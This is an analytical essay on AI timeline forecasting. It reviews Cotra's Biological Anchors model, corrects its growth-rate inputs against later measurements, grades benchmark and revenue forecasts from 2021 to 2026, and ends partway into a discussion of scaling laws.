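*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually known as Biological Anchors, is a draft report that forecasts when transformative AI (TAI) will be developed. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report estimates how much compute it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020, and how fast that requirement will fall as methods improve. It then projects the largest training run that anyone can afford each year, and finds the first year in which that run would meet the requirement.

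Nobody had trained a transformative AI, so Cotra estimated the compute needed to train one from six comparisons with biology. Each comparison gives a wide range of values. The table shows the middle of each range and the weight, which is the probability Cotra gave to that comparison.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Compute needed with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About a thousand times the calculations a human brain performs while growing up | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
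| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from examples lasting seconds or minutes | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from examples lasting hours or days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from examples lasting months or years | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
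| Evolution | All the calculations in all animals' brains since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low, in which case the forecast is no transformative AI this century.

For the three "horizon" anchors, the calculation is

training compute = calculations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra assumed a network that performs about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, ten times the central estimate for the brain, and has slightly fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. The number of training examples it needs grows with the number of parameters. Cotra called the length of an example the "biggest source of uncertainty". A customer-service AI can learn to write plausible English almost word by word, so its examples are very short. An AI that must learn to master a new skill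 over several months may need examples that last for months. Choosing long examples instead of short ones changes the compute requirement by a factor of about ten million.

Cotra then ruled out compute requirements below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and reduced the probability of anything below 10<sup>27</sup>. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft, had used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. If so little compute were enough for a transformative AI, some company would probably have built one.

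Biological Anchors then assumed that the compute requirement would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, until it reached a limit, and that the compute a dollar buys would double every two and a half years. It also assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would then double about every two years until it approached 1% of the output of the largest economy.

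The report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the report's median as about 2050, which was also close to Cotra's overall opinion at the time.

### Forecast and measurement

Epoch AI has since measured most of these growth rates. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach to include AI speeding up AI research, and in 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's model against Epoch's measurements. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten used that check in February 2026 to work out what had gone wrong in Cotra's report. The table compares Cotra's growth rates from 2025 onwards with the measurements.

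| Driver | Cotra's growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training runs | 1.4-fold | about 2.5-fold |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.35- to 1.6-fold |
| Length of training runs | left out | included in the next row |
| Training compute | 1.8-fold | 3.6- to 4-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.4-fold | 10.7- to 12-fold |

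The length of training runs matters because a company that trains for six months instead of three gets twice the compute from the same chips.

For total growth, Alexander compares a forecast of 3.6-fold with a measured 10.7-fold, while Crox compares about 2.5-fold with 12-fold. Alexander's 3.6 looks like a slip, since it is also his figure for the measured growth of training compute alone, and the forecast rates multiply to about 2.4. Crox's 2.5 comes from Davidson's model, which has faster spending growth and slightly slower algorithmic progress than Cotra's.

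The measured totals differ because Epoch AI's figures for spending and compute per dollar don't multiply to its figure for training compute. Spending growth of 2.6-fold times a 1.35-fold gain in compute per dollar gives 3.5-fold growth in training compute, while a direct count gives about 4.6-fold. Alexander's total is near the lower figure, and Crox's is between the two.

Alexander says that Cotra was close on spending, although the table shows 1.4-fold growth a year in Cotra's forecast and 2.5-fold in reality. Cotra expected faster growth at first, from about $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, or 2.2-fold a year. That rate was nearly right, but the starting point was too high. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that, as of 2023, Epoch AI estimated the cost of the most expensive run so far at less than $100 million.

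The share of the error due to algorithmic progress depends on which spending growth rate the forecast uses. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress explains a little over half of the gap between 2.4-fold and 10.7-fold, and spending explains most of the rest. With the faster spending growth that Cotra expected before 2025, the forecast rises to about 3.7-fold, and algorithmic progress explains nearly four-fifths of the smaller gap.

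### Why the estimate of algorithmic progress was low

Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They trained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. Over the period, the compute required halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year.

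Cotra then slowed this down to a halving every two to three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear score, but not on transformative AI, which doesn't exist yet, so improvements would have to carry over from image classifiers or language models. Transformative AI might also need separate advances in several skills, such as vision and language.

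This adjustment explains about a third of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from the study, whose 1.7-fold figure is also well below 3-fold. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten with task difficulty. By 2019 researchers had found most of the easy ways to match a 2012 classifier, but there was still plenty to improve at the frontier. Cotra had good reason to think a narrow task would exaggerate progress, but the task was also easy, which seems to have mattered more.

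The problem with Hernandez and Brown's estimate was probably its old performance target more than its focus on image classification. In December 2022, Epoch AI estimated from historical data that the compute required for image classification halved every nine months, or about 2.5-fold progress a year. That is much closer to the figure for language models than to Hernandez and Brown's.

Cotra had reported having "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and having spent less time on this input than on any other. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) criticized the price, spending and algorithm inputs as under-researched. Most of the work had gone into the compute requirement, the hardest input to check.

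Superforecasters also expected slow algorithmic progress, although they had two more years of evidence than Cotra did. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, they forecast training efficiency for image classifiers. Their median forecast implies that the compute needed for training would halve every 1.6 years, or about 1.5-fold progress a year.

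### What the corrected numbers give

A simplified version of the model shows how much each growth rate matters. OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. The medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, so effective compute has to grow 300-billion-fold from GPT-3's level to reach it.

| Growth rates | Effective compute per year | Lines meet in about |
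|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.4-fold | 2050 |
| Only training compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 2037 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 5.5-fold | 2036 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 2031 |

This leaves out the other anchors, Cotra's faster early spending, and the limits on growth, but it gives nearly the same median as the full model. Either correction alone removes at least about two-thirds of the difference between 2050 and 2031.

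For the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra assumed that better methods could cut the compute requirement by a factor of a thousand at most. At the original rate of 1.3-fold a year, reaching that limit takes 26 years, so it hardly affected the forecast. At the corrected rate of 3-fold a year, it takes just over six. If the limit is real, only growth in training compute can close the remaining gap, and training compute reaches the requirement in about 2035 instead of 2031. A forecaster who corrects a growth rate therefore also has to reconsider any assumption about how long the growth can last.

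Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. Crox changed the growth rates, but also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model assumes that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes a million-fold increase in effective compute, so this estimate lowered the compute needed for full automation, from 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup>.

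| Version of Davidson's model | AI can automate the whole economy |
|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 |
| With measured growth rates | late 2034 |
| With the lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| With both | late 2028 |

The 2030 date in Alexander's account is Crox's rounded summary of several scenarios, which range from 2026 to 2035. Correcting the growth rates alone makes the date about six years earlier. The rest of the shift depends on the 2.5% figure, which Crox admits is hard to support with data.

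Correcting the speed therefore moves the date by about as much as correcting the target. If transformative AI did arrive in 2030, that alone wouldn't show which of the original inputs had been wrong.

Transformative AI has not arrived yet. The corrected forecasts agree with what many people in AI now expect, and Alexander says only that 2030 "matches the current vibes". The growth rates have been tested against data, but the compute requirement has not. Few of the forecast dates can be checked yet. With 10.7-fold growth, the lifetime anchor implies transformative AI in 2025, which was wrong. Crox's most aggressive scenario, in which AI can do every task by the end of 2026, will almost certainly be wrong too.

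Even the measured rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. In the simplified model, with training compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the Epoch AI essay's best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year moves the forecast from 2031 to 2027. The low end of the essay's range gives 2033. The high end gives 2025, so either that rate of progress is too high or the medium-horizon anchor is too low.

### What the critics got right

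Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, rejected the whole approach. He objected, among other things, that the brain's computation is weak evidence of how much a machine of a different design would need, and that progress would come from new paradigms rather than gradual gains in efficiency. As Astral Codex Ten retold the argument in 2022, a steady 50-fold gain in efficiency since the days before deep learning would imply that the old methods could match any AI of 2021 with 50 times the compute, which Yudkowsky thought absurd.

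The defence is that Cotra's rate covers ordinary improvements, not rare paradigm changes. Alexander argues that no such change had happened by early 2026, and that progress had mostly followed measurable trends in compute. He also finds that the strange anchors hardly affected the forecast, since the highest and lowest cancel out and keeping only the middle one gives nearly the same result. With the simplified model's original growth rates, a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the forecast date by only 2.6 years.

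Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, though. He had argued that if existing methods were going to take until then, people would find something better first. Existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected, so his argument was not tested.

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended mostly on one assumption, that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, would continue. He added briefly that the algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers. This second criticism turned out to be the better one, because compute per dollar has grown about as fast as Cotra assumed, while algorithms have not improved at the rate she assumed.

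Hadshar provides separate evidence that a few inputs decide the result. The Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' predictions into Cotra's model without changing its compute requirement, and the model's median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The largest cause was spending on the most expensive training run. Cotra expected it to double every 2.5 years on average, while the superforecasters expected it to double every 8.4 years. The superforecasters had also forecast that the most expensive run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, but a run had already exceeded that by 2023. They didn't accept the model even with their own inputs, which gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Their own median answer was 3.75%. Nostalgebraist was right that one or two inputs decide the date, but it was harder to know in advance which ones.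 It was spending in this comparison and mainly algorithmic progress in the check against later data.

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the forecast was also overconfident, because Cotra used a wide distribution for the compute requirement but single values for the halving time of compute prices and for algorithmic progress. Suppose a forecaster using the simplified model in 2020 had given equal chances to algorithmic progress of 1.3-fold a year, Hernandez and Brown's 1.7-fold, and 3-fold. The lines would have met in 2050, 2043 or 2036, respectively. The middle date would still have been too late by today's expectations, but the forecast would have given a one-in-three chance to 2036. According to Alexander, the actual report gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the current median forecast.

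This criticism is probably the most useful, because acting on it didn't require knowing the right answer. Cotra had written that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment, and that some readers would want to adjust the other way. Because the model used a single number for the adjustment, its result couldn't reflect that doubt.

The last criticism is about the forecaster. A commenter on Alexander's post at Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure might have more or less fixed the answer in advance. If Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, the commenter argued, Cotra would have adjusted another input to keep the date reasonable. The commenter meant the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not deliberate deception. The evidence offered is that Cotra's median moved to 2040 in 2022, in the same direction as general opinion, and that Cotra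 attributed the change mainly to further thought and conversation, not to events.

Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom, because hardly any other study of algorithmic progress existed and the remaining inputs were roughly right. The commenter answered that the 2022 update shortened the forecast through about five changes, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress, so Cotra could have reached an earlier date in other ways. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that Cotra settled on the date before choosing the inputs. Cotra also said the model's result was close to her overall opinion, but the influence between the two could have run in either direction.

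The corrected forecasts may also have been influenced by prevailing opinion. Crox's estimate that AI could do 2.5% of research tasks was a judgement made in early 2025. By then, people inside AI companies were already predicting human-level AI within a few years, and the estimate helped produce a date that agreed with them.

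## How far off have forecasts of AI benchmarks been?

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked within a year or two, so there are now enough to judge, whereas nobody can score the Biological Anchors forecast until transformative AI arrives. Most benchmark forecasts were too low, some by a very wide margin, although one large group of forecasters predicted 2025 benchmark scores well.

### Contests and surveys up to 2022

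In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a forecasting contest on two benchmarks, MMLU (the multiple-choice exam) and MATH (problems from competitions for strong high-school students). Superforecasters at the forecasting company Hypermind predicted the best scores that AI would reach by June 2022. The results are on Planned Obsolescence, the blog where Cotra publishes.

| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
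|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

The forecasters thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress and believed most colleagues expected less still. Extrapolating from model size would not have helped, because MATH's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew. A year later Steinhardt registered forecasts for mid-2023, and these were good. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of the predicted range and the MMLU result at the 66th.

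The research group AI Impacts surveys researchers about milestones instead of scores. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges their overall view of the pace to have been "just right", though they overestimated progress in game playing and robotics and underestimated it in language and programming. The mid-2022 survey was less accurate. Researchers expected it to take years before AI could write an essay for a high-school history class, but it could do so a few months later.

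The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also held in 2022, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on particular risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known outcomes. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the actual outcomes of the AI questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
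|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four misses are not independent, because better language models raised all four results. Anyone who underestimated language models would have been wrong about all of them.

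The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups had forecast 0.32 and 0.60 million. The forecasters therefore weren't pessimistic about all new technology. They may have expected most technologies to improve at a moderate pace, and so underestimated AI and overestimated carbon capture.

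Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a no-change forecast or a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either.

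Forecasters in another tournament, held on Metaculus with cash prizes, underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute and, to a lesser extent, economic measures of AI, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. By the early 2020s, it was therefore reasonable to think that people underrate benchmark progress and overrate its practical effects, but forecasts for 2025 made the opposite errors.

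### The 2025 survey

In December 2024 and the following weeks, AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 participants were mostly early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
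|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | open-ended machine-learning problems, where 1 is a strong human solution | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

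These forecasts were good overall. Three of the five scores more than doubled in a year, which forecasters expected on OSWorld and FrontierMath but not on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Their stated uncertainty was also about right. Their 80% ranges contained the result 87% of the time on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, but only 70% of the time on Cybench.

Some of the success on FrontierMath was luck, because partway through the survey OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24% on the benchmark. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards.

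Cotra, who came third in the survey, overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. In the January 2026 review on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the benchmark forecasts somewhat too high and the revenue forecast much too low.

### Revenue

The survey also asked about annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The median forecast of the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% ranges contained the result, the lowest share for any question.

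An outdated starting point explains about half of this miss. AI Digest told respondents that the three companies' revenue was $4.7 billion, but that number used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of 2024, the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implies 3.4-fold growth, which would have given nearly $22 billion from the correct starting point. The rest of the miss comes from underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Epoch AI also considers the old baseline insufficient to explain the whole miss.

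Forecasts for 2026 also look low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Cotra forecast $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and called this roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times the 2025 figure. A fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion. Todd himself forecast $225 billion for the leading companies and thinks this may turn out too high.

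The survey's respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. Although they knew that AI would improve quickly, they underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

### Forecasts for 2026

Todd's forecasts are an unusually clear example of identifying the right causes but misjudging how much progress they would produce. In March 2025, Todd argued that four drivers of progress would keep working until 2028: pretraining (the first stage of training, on large amounts of text), reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and better software for running models as agents. All four have kept working so far. But Todd also predicted what would happen by the end of 2026 if the trend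 continued, and about half of those predictions were too slow.

In August 2025 Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public answer new questions every month. The table compares some of the forecasts that Todd, Cotra and the panel made for the end of 2026 with what had happened well before that date.

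| Who and when | Quantity | Forecast for end of 2026 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, from August 2025 | FrontierMath | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% | 33% within weeks |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon | 24 hours | about 12 hours in February |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

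Todd's FrontierMath forecast was oddly low compared with the AI Digest survey. Months earlier, the survey's respondents had forecast a score of 40% for the end of 2025, while Todd expected less than that for the end of 2026. Todd was still more optimistic than most of the panel. Not all of the panel's forecasts were bad, and Todd's forecast of 6 hours for the 80% time horizon seems to be on track.

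LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. The panel's median expert expected the best score on its hardest problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, scored 33% just after the survey closed in December 2025.

That miss is smaller than it looks, because the hard subset had only 15 problems. One reader pointed out that the four best models had each solved one problem, and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 5 out of 15 has a 95% range from about 15% to 58%, so the model's underlying success rate is uncertain. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, probably on a different set of problems, because the benchmark changes over time.

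Cotra's median forecast for time horizons at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of anything above about 40. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours, but Cotra raised the median in case the faster recent pace continued. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about 5. In March, seven weeks after making the forecast, Cotra guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

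The panel forecast time horizons between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The best 80% horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports. With nearly eight months left in the year, AI had already passed the public's forecast and almost reached the other two.

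### A Millennium Prize problem

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. According to Todd, their median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, made with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct. The proof came about 28 years before the median date the researchers had forecast.

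Whether the proof strictly counts depends on how much of the work AI has to do. Alpöge guided Claude over months of repeated attempts, according to the Quanta Magazine account summarised by Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Todd's description of the researchers' question doesn't settle whether such help is allowed, and other forecasters answered questions with clearer conditions:

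- The LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or "substantially assist" in solving one, by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Riemann proof meets that condition.
- Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI that operates independently, and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. The Riemann proof does not meet these conditions.

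The 2054 forecast is hard to defend even on the strict reading. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, most of which its model had produced from a single prompt. Todd also credits AI with solving a Millennium Prize problem in September, before the Riemann proof.

AI researchers' forecasts about software were much closer. In the previous edition of the survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI would build a payment-processing website on its own by 2028. By early 2026, AI agents had written a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions.

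Forecasters who followed AI closely also missed the progress in mathematics. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Todd hadn't expected FrontierMath to saturate so soon and had assumed a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. In January 2026 Cotra listed five things that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by the end of the year, with about 80% confidence in each. One was writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and that prediction looks wrong. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who expected such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

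### Where the errors came from

Old baselines affected benchmark forecasts as well as revenue forecasts. The LEAP experts forecast growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run trend. The same growth from 3.1 hours would have given nearly 7 hours. Todd dates the 3-hour result to April, so the model that achieved it probably existed while panelists were still using the old figure. Forecasters can reduce this error by checking for recent results, but they can't see models that companies haven't announced.

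Expecting a return to the slower trend was a bigger problem for 2026. AI scores had been rising faster since 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether that would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but progress stayed on the fast one. Cotra's 24 hours was a similar compromise. Compromising was sensible after a few months of unusual data, but it became harder to justify as evidence for the faster trend accumulated. The OBR's expectation that British productivity growth would return to its old rate became harder to justify in the same way.

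Some forecasters misread low scores. Todd had not fully appreciated how much progress a rise from 2% to 4% represents on an S-shaped curve. The experts who forecast LiveCodeBench Pro may have made the same mistake. The best models had solved one of 15 hard problems, and a forecast of 14% amounts to solving about one more in a year.

Some respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, because skill at hacking would bring unwelcome scrutiny, but companies reported them. Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, and it did. The same reasoning about scrutiny may have lowered that forecast, but Epoch AI thought the larger reason for the miss was that respondents underestimated how much a model could help someone without expertise create such a threat.

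Most of these errors made forecasts too low, but some forecasts were too high. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey expected the score on SWE-bench Verified to rise quickly to about 90%, because scores usually rise fast in the steep part of the curve. It reached 81%. On RE-Bench, a few people forecast scores above 1.82, Epoch AI's estimate of the highest possible score.

### When the measure runs out

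Saturation makes a score look more precise while it becomes less informative. On a benchmark of *n* tasks, the statistical error in the log-odds of a score *p* is roughly

error = 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

With 100 tasks, the results are:

| Score | Error in the score | Error in the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 0.20 |
| 90% | 3 points | 0.33 |
| 98% | 1.4 points | 0.71 |
| 99% | 1 point | 1.0 |

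On a 100-task benchmark, a score of 98% has a smaller margin of error than a score of 50%, but the capability estimated from it, measured in log-odds, is about three and a half times as uncertain. The estimate at 98% depends on the two tasks the model failed. If the model solved one of them on another attempt, its log-odds would rise by 0.70, while one extra success at 50% would add only 0.04.

The time horizon has a similar problem, even though its scale has no upper limit. When a model succeeds at most of the tasks, METR's fitted curve falls to 50% only among the longest ones, and there are few of those to determine where the curve lies. The human completion times for long tasks are also more often guesses. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to about two years of progress at the long-run pace.

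The interval was too wide to establish that progress had sped up. At the long-run pace, the horizon would have grown from almost 5 hours to about 6 between the two Claude models, and 6 hours is within the interval. Cotra relied partly on results from individual tasks instead. The suite had 19 software tasks that would take people an estimated eight hours or more. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. These results are better evidence than the central estimate of 12 hours, although they don't show how much longer the tasks could be before the model failed.

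A saturated measure can also make a forecast impossible to score. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its May 2026 tasks, so it may never be clear whether 24 or 100 hours was the better forecast for the end of 2026. Forecasts of the 80% horizon stay testable for longer because it is shorter than the 50% horizon. New tasks would help, but Cotra doubts METR can create them fast enough, and suspects the time horizon may lose its meaning for very long tasks. A month's work usually divides into smaller pieces, so an AI that can reliably do 80-hour pieces and coordinate them might handle a project of any length, although Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work.

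Other problems affect the outcome even when scores are in the middle of the range. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web data. The 24% baseline for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while Epoch AI's highest score for the model was about 19%. On SWE-bench Verified, 5% to 10% of the problems may contain errors, and the models Epoch AI tested had together solved 87% of them, so a forecast of 88% may have been close to the practical maximum.

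### Have forecasters learned?

Forecasters have learned from some of their mistakes. Steinhardt's second set of forecasts was much better than the first, and the AI Digest respondents expected large gains on hard benchmarks. Todd says that correcting two mistakes, about the trend and about low scores, made later forecasts more accurate. But forecasters haven't reliably applied what they learned from one year to the next. Cotra forecast too much benchmark progress for 2025 and too little for 2026.

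The LEAP panel has adjusted slowly. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts raised their average rating of AI's likely importance by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. In the same survey, the median forecast for when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The experts' date was later than the slow trend of one doubling every seven months implied, since even from the old baseline of 1.5 hours that trend reaches eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

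In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than people who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about existential risk. So far, a person's record on benchmarks is weak evidence for or against their view of AI's future.

Todd judges that company leaders did better than most forecasters. Todd finds that they were mostly a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually happened within six to 18. Their record is much worse in the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Of its five settled predictions, only the one about a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad came true. The four misses include predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code, by Sam Altman of OpenAI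 that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

Five predictions are too few to settle the matter, and the Ledger deliberately collects the loudest ones. It also grades each prediction as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true a year late counts the same as one that is wrong by decades. If Todd's rule is right, leaders can miss most of their deadlines and still be closer than the researchers who expected 2054. Leaders see unreleased models before anyone else, which should improve their forecasts, but they also gain from excitement about AI, which should make their forecasts too optimistic. The AI 2027 scenario, whose writers did not run a leading AI company, was also too fast but fairly close. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that progress on the scenario's measurable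 predictions has run at about 75% of the forecast pace. But the scenario put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

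## Do scaling laws predict what a model will be able to do?

AI researchers can forecast unusually well how accurately a language model will predict text before they train it. They use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data and training compute. Benchmark scores and time horizons, which most forecasters have recently underestimated, are much more loosely related to that error.

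### The formula

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error, usually called the loss, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. An error of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. The basic scaling law is

error = floor + b × C<sup>−α</sup>

Here *C* is training compute, and *b* and α are constants that researchers estimate from past training runs. The floor is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because the next word is not always predictable.

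The formula is very sensitive to α. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes 2<sup>1/α</sup> times as much compute, which is about 1,000 times if α is 0.1 and about a million times if α is 0.05. Published estimates of α differ by more than a factor of two. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found an α of about 0.05 with a formula that has no floor. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives 0.155 to 0.178 for a later study whose formula has a floor. At those values, halving the error above the floor takes 50 to 90 times the compute.

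Much of the gap comes from the floor. Suppose the error is 2.4 today, the floor is 1.8 and α is 0.178. A formula without a floor can match today's error and rate of improvement if its α is 0.0445. The table shows the error each formula predicts.

| Increase in compute | Formula with a floor | Formula without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.20 | 2.17 |
| 100-fold | 2.06 | 1.96 |
| Million-fold | 1.85 | 1.30 |

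The two formulas still nearly agree after a tenfold increase, so noisy data might not distinguish them. After a millionfold increase, one predicts an error well below the lowest possible value. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of this in their data.

### How Kaplan and Chinchilla came to disagree

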